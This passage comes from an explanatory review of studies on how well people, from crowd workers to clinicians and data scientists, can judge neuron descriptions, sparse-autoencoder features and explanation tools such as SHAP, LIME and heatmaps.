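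The choices were also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale and then made it harder. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

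The study mainly tested whether bigger networks are easier to interpret, and found that they were not, although each unit in a bigger network could respond to a narrower range of things. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from one million images to 400 million, but neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs whichever network they saw, and they did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

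If 10,000 photographs were ranked by how strongly they activate a unit, the easy task would use the very top and bottom, and the harder task would use photographs around the hundredth place from either end. Those are still far apart in the ranking, but accuracy on the harder task dropped sharply when the crowd workers were given photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they were given synthetic images. The workers had mostly learned what the images that activated the unit most strongly looked like, and knew much less about how it responded to the 98 per cent in between.

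### Scoring a description in words

Researchers who study language models usually want a written description of what a unit responds to, such as "words for fruit", which a picture-matching test does not require. They therefore need a way to score the description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, introduced the best-known method. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

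A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. GPT-4 first saw the excerpts that had activated a neuron most, along with the activations, and wrote a short description. Another copy of GPT-4 then received the description and some text, without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the real ones *a*:

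r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The following example uses invented numbers and only five tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words for fruit" | Predicted from "fruit and words describing it" |
|---|---|---|---|
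| ripe | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| plums | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| apples | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The real activations average 4, so their differences from the average are 0, 4, −4, −2 and 2. The predictions from "words for fruit" also average 4, with differences of −4, 6, −4, −4 and 6. Multiplying each real difference by the matching predicted one and adding the results gives 60. The squared differences add up to 40 for the real activations and 120 for the predictions, so the score is 60 / √(40 × 120), or 0.87. The longer description scores 0.94 because it accounts for some of the activity on "ripe" and "green". Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

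Real scores were much lower. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, a share that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives as 0.33 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the study that most of the neurons these high-scoring descriptions covered were "not very interesting". The average in one of the earlier layers was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a summary that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) wrote for a university course.

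OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by human contractors. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a description, and people comparing descriptions preferred the ones with higher scores, which suggests that the score measures something a human reader would recognise. The study compared contractors with GPT-4, so it does not show whether AI researchers would have written better descriptions than the contractors did. Spotting that a neuron responds to the second half of a simile requires skill with language more than knowledge of neural networks.

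The human lead over automated methods seems to have been short-lived. Atkinson and Feucht describe a later system called MAIA, which creates and edits images to test hypotheses about a unit. Its developers built artificial neurons, so they knew exactly what each one responded to, and gave human experimenters the same tools as MAIA. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experimenters'. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also found that language models' descriptions were similar to people's. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an automated method described units in an image network and predicted their activations better than human users did, but the comparison covered only two units.

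### Neuronpedia, a game that became a laboratory

In 2023 the developer Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia, a website meant to become a Wikipedia of neurons. He designed it as a game that required no technical knowledge. Players looked at text that had activated a neuron, then voted for an existing description or wrote their own. One early player reported that it was not hard to think of a plausible description for most neurons, and that most seemed to be about grammar or parts of words.

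A plausible description can be wrong, so the game had players check one another's work. Lin's progress notes, *Neuronpedia*, report about 20,000 descriptions and 10,000 verifications. As with the posts on Mamun's site, agreement shows only that a description fits the examples people saw, which here were the texts that most activated the neuron.

Joseph Bloom, a researcher, then contributed about 295,000 pages of data, each on one feature he had extracted from a language model. The players' 20,000 descriptions would have covered less than 7 per cent of these features, even with no duplicates. Lin dropped the game, and *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* presented the site as a tool for specialists. The change is not evidence that the players had done badly, because people are too slow to describe this many features. EleutherAI estimated that an open language model could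 describe 1.5 million for about $1,300.

In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) still offers the site's tools free to "absolutely everyone". Visitors can search for features, see what activates them and change their activations while a model writes. Language models now write many of the feature descriptions. One labelling method, listed as *np_token-act-pair-logits*, is a modified version of OpenAI's. Since May 2025, the language model using this method has also received the tokens that a feature makes more likely to come next, and an instruction to leave out padding such as "phrases related to".

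### Features that cut across neurons

Bloom's features were not neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a short description can't cover everything such a neuron responds to. One likely reason is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes all the activations in one layer and tries to rebuild them by adding together a few patterns from a long list:

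x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here *x* is the list of the layer's activations, each *d* is a learned pattern across its neurons, and each *z* is how strongly that pattern is present. Nearly all the *z* values have to be zero. The SAE in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 patterns but can use only 64 of them for any one token. This limit tends to make each pattern stand for something fairly specific. Researchers call these patterns features too, although training doesn't guarantee that they match human concepts.

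To label a feature, researchers typically show a language model some texts that activate it and some that don't. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten of each, with the active tokens marked. Non-experts can do this too. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English described 30 features and predicted when they would be active, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini, a small language model, 97.3 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate their agreement, since two judges who mostly answer "inactive" will often agree. The correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74.

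*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asks people to find an intruder, the one example that does not belong with the others. The task needs no description of the feature, so it tests whether people can see a pattern in the examples themselves. On 56 features, people found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They usually found the features easier to interpret than a language model did. Accuracy fell when the examples came from weaker activations but stayed well above chance, a more encouraging result than the crowd workers' on image networks.

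Ordinary reading is enough for these tasks, but some descriptions need a domain expert. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students in computational linguistics checked how GPT-4 had sorted features into types such as semantic (about meaning) and syntactic (about grammar). They reclassified 11 per cent of the features GPT-4 had labelled semantic.

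A person who speaks another language may notice that a feature's label doesn't hold in that language when neither an AI expert nor the labelling program would. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) took features whose labels described a meaning and tested them on that meaning in Serbian, which has Latin and Cyrillic alphabets that can be converted letter by letter. The features failed to respond to it up to four times as often as within English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A label such as "expressions of gratitude" may describe only how the feature behaves in the languages the model saw most in training, and nothing in the label indicates this limit.

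### Testing more than the best examples

Human ratings of descriptions often have a similar weakness. Raters usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most and say whether the description fits them. Suppose a unit responds only to dalmatians and its description is "dogs". Every top picture shows a dog, so raters accept the description even though it is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, therefore had crowd workers say whether a concept was present in a much wider range of pictures, then correlated the answers with the unit's activations.

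This makes the raters' mistakes more important. Even with clear concepts such as lizards, the crowd workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, a rater with that error rate will mark about 9 of them, along with about 129 photographs that have no lizard. One "yes" therefore means only a 6 per cent chance of a lizard:

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

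If three raters all say "yes", and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Oikarinen and his co-authors used this kind of calculation to combine ratings, and chose the photographs most likely to affect the result. Without these two methods, testing one description of one unit would have cost around $600. They first estimated that the methods together cut the cost about 150-fold, but gave a figure of about 40-fold in the later conference version.

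On the cheaper test, the best overall of the automated descriptions compared for units in image networks were weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". They beat more fluent descriptions by language models, which are easier to read, because a unit that responds to two things needs a description that names both.

Automated tests can also have hidden shortcuts. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had scored. OpenAI's files list the excerpts that activate each neuron most, followed by random ones. A rule that ignored the description and predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts scored 0.227, while GPT-4, using the descriptions, scored 0.160. Chen picked the rule after seeing the data, which favours it, but a score of 0.2 is not enough to show that a description is good.

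Chen found another shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored tests, where a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a short text fit a description. Most of the texts that activated the feature had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. By Chen's reconstruction of the marks, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked would give a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The models rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where this rule was wrong, so they had probably not been using it. Chen also tried text cut at random places, which removes the clue. One model's predictions then scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions swapped between features. This simple check showed that the descriptions did contain real information.

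### From a label to a cause

Even a description that passes all these tests covers only what makes a unit active, not what its activity does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. Its description and score would be the same in either case, and a person could not tell which by reading more excerpts.

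A single word also activates many units at once. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the features active on the word "growing" in one passage. The top two respond to the "-ing" form of "grow", and others respond to different aspects of the word's role in the text. The paper uses this case because unusually few features were active. When more features are active and some are hard to interpret, a reader cannot tell from the labels which ones affected the model's next word, or whether several had to act together.

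To test for a cause, specialists change an activation and watch the output. Bills and colleagues did this with what they call ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht set out as a formula. The researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from its description and measure how far the model's choice of next token shifts. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation, which amounts to a description with no information in it:

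score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations / shift with average activation)

If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8, which means the description preserves most of the neuron's contribution to the output. Because this score takes a lot of computation, the study relied mainly on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) got less reassuring results when it tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions. It first checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text. The average F1 score was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. It then tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions through to the output, and found little or no sign that they did.

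Suppose a neuron is active whenever a text mentions France. A researcher records the neuron's activation while the model reads "The capital of Italy is", then puts that value into the neuron while the model completes "The capital of France is". If this neuron alone represented the country, the model would now answer "Rome". But if a few hundred other neurons also represent France, the model will still answer "Paris", even though the description of the neuron was right.

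The researcher can then swap larger groups of neurons until the answer changes, and look for the smallest group that still changes it. Swapping random groups of the same size shows whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. Asking for the capital of Spain shows whether the swap affects the country in the question or just makes the model say "Rome". Choosing these comparisons takes training, and running them requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give to users of their commercial models.

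Neuronpedia lets anyone turn up a feature labelled "coffee" in the models it hosts and see whether the model starts to write about coffee. If it does, the feature can cause such writing, but the model may not rely on it when it normally discusses coffee. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out, the feature could also respond to something missing from its automatic description. A better test is to switch the feature off while the model answers ordinary questions about coffee, and compare the effect with that of switching off unrelated features that are just as active.

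## Doctors and data scientists who were given explanation tools

Few people who work with an AI system look at its individual units. A doctor or a data scientist is more likely to use an explanation tool, a program that gives a reason for each of a model's outputs. The reason may be a set of similar cases, a heatmap laid over an X-ray or a score for each input feature. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that people who know medicine will recognise a bad reason.

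### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Domain knowledge is hard to vary in an experiment because volunteers can't acquire it in an afternoon. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, got round this by using handwritten numerals. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's readings of single digits, half written in the numerals used in English and half in Kannada script, from southern India. Everyone judged both sets, so the same people were experts when judging the familiar numerals and novices when judging the Kannada ones.

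Each half contained 12 correct readings and 9 errors. With every reading, participants saw three similar training images that had influenced it. Before each half, they saw a standard version of every numeral with its value, so they could compare shapes even in Kannada.

| | English digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people spotted | 77% | 43% |
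| Average time on a correct reading | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The participants did not know how much a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Someone who grew up with English digits knows that a 2 can be written with or without a loop, but an 8 needs a closed loop at the top. One standard picture of a Kannada numeral does not show which loops matter. Because they were unsure, participants tended to agree with the network. They rated their agreement with its incorrect readings of Kannada numerals at 3.15 on average, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

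Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people judge the network's correct readings of the unfamiliar numerals, but not its errors. The experiment can't show that the examples helped, because every participant saw them. Someone who always agreed with the network would have accepted all its correct readings and spotted none of its errors, and the Kannada results tend towards this pattern. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which used only English digits, included people who saw no examples. Compared with them, people who saw examples rated the network's errors as less wrong, although they still recognised them as errors.

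Examples could plausibly have this effect. If the network reads a sloppy 4 as a 9, the training images that influenced it are probably 9s that look like the sloppy 4. These images explain the error accurately but also make it look reasonable. A person who knows the digits well can still see that the digit is a 4.

Participants also rated the examples most helpful for correct readings of English digits, where they needed help least. Ford and Keane suspect that people credit an explanation when they can easily see that the answer is right. This is another reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings.

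Domain knowledge made a large difference in this experiment, but mainly because people who had it already knew the right answer, whereas doctors often have to act before anyone knows it.

### Heatmaps and a biased diagnostic model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Like the StarCraft commentators, they knew the subject well but not the AI system. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

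The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with ratings from an AI model. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, but the researchers had trained it to be biased for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had based its rating on. The Hospitalist defines accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate when working alone.

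| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The researchers estimated the benefit of a heatmap with the biased model at 2.3 points after rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have made matters slightly worse, done nothing or undone more than half of the damage, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it. Jabbour and colleagues write that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval supports.

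Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. A highlight on bone is harder to dismiss than one on the hospital's name, as in Gilpin and colleagues' example, because ribs lie across the lungs in every chest X-ray and a coloured patch there could mean several things. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to know that models learn shortcuts, which medical training does not teach. The clinician also had to guess that bone density was standing in for age, and then disregard the rating.

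The experiment shows that clinical training was not enough to protect people from the biased model, with or without a heatmap. It does not show that the clinicians needed AI training, because no group had such training. The study also had no lay group, so it cannot show how much medical knowledge helped. People with none might have followed the biased model even further.

Clinicians choosing antidepressants did no better with explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), their average accuracy was 0.357 without a recommendation and fell to 0.262 when they received a wrong recommendation with an explanation based on the patient's features. When the recommendation was correct, no type of explanation made a significant difference.

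An explanation can do this kind of damage because clinicians take it seriously. "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink," a senior doctor told the interviewers for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). Rethinking is sensible when the explanation comes from a colleague or a good model. A senior nurse in the same study thought junior staff, who were still learning, needed explanations more than senior staff. If the experiment with Kannada numerals is any guide, junior staff may also be the least able to tell when an explanation supports a mistake.

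More recent work has found that an AI's prediction helps far more than the explanation that comes with it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The study was one of only about one in six that the review judged to have a low risk of bias.

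*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is more favourable to explanations, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they don't understand.

### How a tool divides up the credit

Many explanation tools use feature attribution. The best-known of these tools for data in tables is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output.

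Suppose the mushroom app used only two features, the background and the gills, to produce a score from 0 to 100 for "jack-o'-lantern". The photograph of a chanterelle beside a log scores 60. To divide the credit for that score between the features, the tool also has to work out what the app would score with only some of the information. It fills in a missing feature with values from other photographs, called the reference set, and averages the resulting scores.

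| Features taken from this photograph | Score for "jack-o'-lantern" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| Background only | 80 |
| Gills only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

The background's contribution depends on when the tool adds it. If the background comes first, the score rises from 30 to 80. If it comes after the gills, the score rises from 20 to 60. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

background = ½ × (80 − 30) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 45

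gills = ½ × (20 − 30) + ½ × (60 − 80) = −15

Adding the two values to the starting 30 gives the app's actual score, 30 + 45 − 15 = 60. With more features, calculating the values exactly means averaging over every possible order. Twenty features can be present or missing in more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually estimates the values or uses a shortcut designed for a particular type of model.

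LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, such as a weighted sum of the features, and uses the weights as the features' scores.

The 45 correctly measures how much this background added to this output compared with the reference set, so a different reference set can give a different value. If every reference photograph showed a mushroom beside a log, with the same mix of gills as before, the score with neither feature would be 80. The background's Shapley value would be 0, even though the app had not changed.

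A user can easily mistake the 45 for the answer to a what-if question. She might expect the score to fall from 60 to 15 if the log were moved out of the picture. According to the table, the average score with other backgrounds would be 20, but one particular new background might give 5 or 50, and she would have to take the photograph to find out.

The score also doesn't show why the app learned to rely on wood, or whether wood is a good sign of a jack-o'-lantern. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. For example, a model might predict a higher risk of death for a patient because she takes a certain drug. If doctors give that drug mostly to the sickest patients, the prediction could be accurate, but stopping the drug could kill her.

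Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of Alice, whose spam filter has caught a message. They list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter caught this message, what distinguishes spam from normal email and why the filter disagrees with her. They argue that explanation algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of features people can interpret. An explanation of the filter may not tell Alice what distinguishes spam from normal email, because the filter may have learned the wrong distinction.

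Even the question these algorithms can address involves two difficulties, which Renftle and colleagues call translation and approximation. A real mushroom app receives pixels, so somebody must first translate groups of pixels into "background" and "gills". A function simple enough to read may also leave out part of what a complicated network does.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

People who build models for a living should be better placed than doctors to keep these limits in mind. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first observed 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each explored a model that used US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP. The others had a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to display directly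 because it adds up a separate curve for each feature:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. The participants identified an average of 2.5 problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only four questioned the ages. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

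The tools worked as intended for the ages, since the charts clearly showed the spike. One participant pointed it out, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another, using SHAP, reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were just as willing to deploy it and no more likely to express suspicion about it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction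 meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. Some thought the scores were the predictions themselves.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience and those who read the charts more accurately also gave lower deployment ratings, which was the better judgement given the faults in the data. This is some of the best evidence that AI knowledge improves people's use of explanations, but it comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in detail beforehand. The experienced participants may also have differed in other ways, such as knowing more statistics. Everyone surveyed had at least some experience, so the survey compares people with more and less AI knowledge, not AI experts with lay people.

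There were also exceptions. A participant with two months' experience worried that the spike around age 38 described a very specific group of people who would soon be older. Another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, got an even worse result with faults he had planted. He gave 21 participants a model of Californian house prices and asked them to use SHAP and LIME to check whether it worked as intended. In one version of the data, he had replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records that had house values above $200,000. He had also swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. The explanations therefore made a house's price seem to depend heavily on how far north it was but hardly at all on how far east. Two participants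 found one of the faults using SHAP, and one participant found a fault using LIME. The participants nevertheless said they understood the model well and had confidence in it.

These numbers are too small to show that SHAP is better than LIME. They are also weak evidence about experienced developers, because 14 of the participants were computer science students. Still, detecting the swapped labels took no advanced mathematics. Anyone who pictured a map of California, where the coast is more expensive than the interior, had grounds for suspicion. Weber thinks experienced users may turn to these tools mainly to confirm what they already suspect. If so, a planted fault is an especially hard test, because participants start with no reason to suspect it.

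### The same numbers with and without AI training

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without AI training. The trained group were 96 students on a university AI course who had already taken exams on topics such as reinforcement learning. The untrained group were 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-question test about AI, the students averaged 4.73 and the online workers 0.91.

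Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in chatty English, and another only announced each move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed its Q-values, the estimates of future reward that all three robots used to choose their moves. Nothing on the screen showed what these numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

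The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. A few worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the numbers measured. Others assumed they could use the numbers to find out what went wrong if the robot failed. The numbers were Q-values, which would be of limited use for that because they don't show why one action ranks above another.

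The people without AI training also gave the numbers too much credit, but for a different reason. One "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output was impossible to understand. Unlike the students, they had more confidence in the robot that announced its moves than in the one with the numbers. Its announcements always matched its moves, which some took as a sign that it was working properly.

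The chatty robot ranked highest overall. Its reasons came from a program that Ehsan and colleagues had trained to produce plausible sentences, like those a person might say while making the same moves. The robot actually chose whichever move had the highest Q-value, so the most popular explanation may have had little to do with the calculation. The AI students preferred it at least as clearly as everyone else did.

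The researchers asked participants to rank the robots and give their reasons, but did not test whether participants could predict the robots' behaviour or debug them. The results show that AI training changes what people find convincing, but not whether it makes them better or worse at understanding a system. The students may also have differed from the online workers in other ways, such as age. A short test with labelled numbers would have shown whether the students were right to be confident that they could debug the robot.

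### Whether the tools or the tests are to blame

Poor tools may explain these results. Kaur and colleagues' survey provides good evidence for this. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with more confidence and less mental effort. The two underlying models were about equally accurate, so the format probably mattered. Weber also points out that SHAP and LIME were designed to give a general understanding of a model, not as dedicated debugging tools.

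Other kinds of explanation may work better. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three types: counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, LIME, or another attribution method. Those who saw counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, and higher trust is an advantage only if the model is reliable.

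The participants also had little training. Kaur and colleagues gave the data scientists a printed tutorial with a light overview of the mathematics, but doubted that they had absorbed it. A structured procedure helped strategy gamers find more bugs, so practice with a fixed routine might help data scientists too. One participant asked whether the tool could "follow up" after a user had formed a judgement, and Kaur and colleagues suggest explanations that allow a back-and-forth with the user.

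The tasks were also artificial, which may have made people look less capable than they are. The data scientists knew little about the census data. At work, someone who had collected the ages herself would probably have been surprised that so many people were exactly 38, and she could have checked the original records. Similarly, a clinician with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague before acting on a doubtful rating.

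But artificial conditions can also make people look better. Ford and Keane's network was right about 96 per cent of the time, but the researchers ran it repeatedly to collect enough errors that 43 per cent of the readings they showed were wrong. Someone who uses such a system every day would see an error in only about one reading out of 25, and might stop checking. The data scientists in the first study had another advantage, because the researchers in that study asked them about the features that contained the problems.

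To measure how much expertise helps, researchers could show the biased X-ray model to people with medical training, AI training, both or neither, and give half of each group a heatmap. If people with both kinds of training did best, but only with the heatmap, the heatmap would account for part of their advantage. If they did equally well without it, their advantage would come from being better at doubting a model. None of these studies had all of those groups. Hospitals could also have a clinician who knows that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia examine the heatmap with a data scientist who knows why a model might use it anyway.

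## Experts and chatbots that answer follow-up questions

The doctors and data scientists had charts to read but nobody to ask about them. When one person explains something to another, the listener's questions show what they have misunderstood. Someone who understands both a classifier and its explanation tool might be able to clear up misunderstandings that a chart leaves in place.

### Sixty conversations with a hidden expert

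In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) measured how much such a conversation helps. Their 60 participants came from 19 fields of study, from accountancy to sport science. Two studied computer science, and none did research on XAI. The participants typed questions to what they believed was an AI system, while an XAI expert secretly wrote the answers. This method, called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, let the team test whether a good chatbot would be useful before anyone built one.

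Participants saw explanations of the labels a neural network had given to photographs. Some saw explanations made with LIME, which marked the parts of the picture that mattered most to the label. Others saw explanations made with Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap over the picture. To make the heatmap, Grad-CAM combines the feature maps from one of the network's last layers, weighting each by how much a small change in it would affect the score for the chosen label.

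Before and after the conversation, participants tried to pick the most accurate of three networks, whose accuracies were 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent. The test used five pictures that all three networks had labelled identically, so only the explanations differed. For example, a network that relied on a fish's head and tail was probably better than one that relied on the head alone, because it could still recognise a fish whose head was hidden.

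| | LIME, before | LIME, after | Grad-CAM, before | Grad-CAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of network | 38% | 53% | 82% | 92% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.03 | 5.30 | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Trust in the explanation method (1 to 7) | 4.15 | 4.92 | 4.40 | 5.19 |

All of these increases were statistically significant. But people with LIME started just above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and after talking to an expert they still chose wrongly almost half the time. People with Grad-CAM did well from the start, although they rated their understanding hardly any higher than people with LIME did. They could pick the heatmap that covered most of the animal without knowing how the program had made it.

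The experiment had no comparison group, and everyone took the same test twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A comparison group that spent the same time reading a well-written page would have shown how much the conversation added.

Zhang and colleagues also chose pictures for which the better network had the more reasonable explanation, although better networks don't always have one. Someone who had learned to judge a network by how sensible its heatmap looked would do well on this test but could be misled elsewhere. The researchers did not check whether the extra trust was deserved. One expert told a participant that LIME was particularly effective in fields such as healthcare, but the experiments with clinicians had less encouraging results.

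### What people asked

The participants asked 397 questions, which the researchers sorted by subject.

| Subject | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of explanation methods | What is the explanation model for? | 95 |
| How explanation methods work | Why doesn't LIME highlight the whole leopard? | 91 |
| Basics of machine learning | What is a deep learning model? | 85 |
| Uses, performance and limits of models | How precise is the classifier? | 68 |
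| New explanations | What if the picture shows both fish and people? | 42 |
| Reading the picture | What do red and blue mean? | 16 |

The experts had trouble anticipating these questions. Several participants thought a heatmap showed real heat and that the network recognised animals by their temperature. One asked how anybody could measure the heat of an animal in a picture. Others thought LIME was the classifier.

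Zhang and colleagues inferred that the explanations were easy to read because people asked few questions about how to read the picture, but the confusion about heat suggests otherwise. People who believe the colours show temperatures have no reason to ask what they mean, and a written guide would help them only if its author had anticipated this mistake.

One participant noticed that the classifier and the explanation model seemed to be separate and asked how anyone could be sure they followed the same logic. This is a central problem with tools such as LIME, whose simple model may not match the network it describes. A person without AI training could find the problem, but answering the question takes someone who knows how to compare the two models.

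### Experts writing for readers they cannot see

Experts who write an explanation in advance never hear readers' follow-up questions. For *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 60 scientists who had worked on a certain robot-learning algorithm or on related methods. They told the scientists to write for lay users and let them decide the length. Nine sent usable explanations.

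When lay users read the results, nearly all the explanations turned out to contain concepts that the readers did not know and the experts had not explained. Beierling and colleagues give no exact count. They suggest that the experts may have underestimated the difficulty, since most rated the algorithm as only moderately complex. People who have used an idea such as a "movement primitive" for years can easily forget that it needs explaining. (It is a compact description of a movement, which the algorithm adjusts.)

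The researchers then had ten people without a technical background train a robot arm to play miniature golf. The robot made two strokes at a time, and the person could "like" one, both or neither. Afterwards, the participants watched a recording and explained what they had been doing.

The participants understood that the robot varied its strokes at random and that their ratings went into the algorithm. Most of what they said concerned the ball, the cup and the speed of the stroke. The experts had mentioned none of these, because the algorithm works the same way for any task. But the participants did not know that the algorithm treats each rating as a reward and adjusts later strokes to increase the reward. Earlier research by Thomaz and Breazeal had found that people sometimes reward a robot to motivate it, but a good rating for a poor stroke teaches the robot to repeat it.

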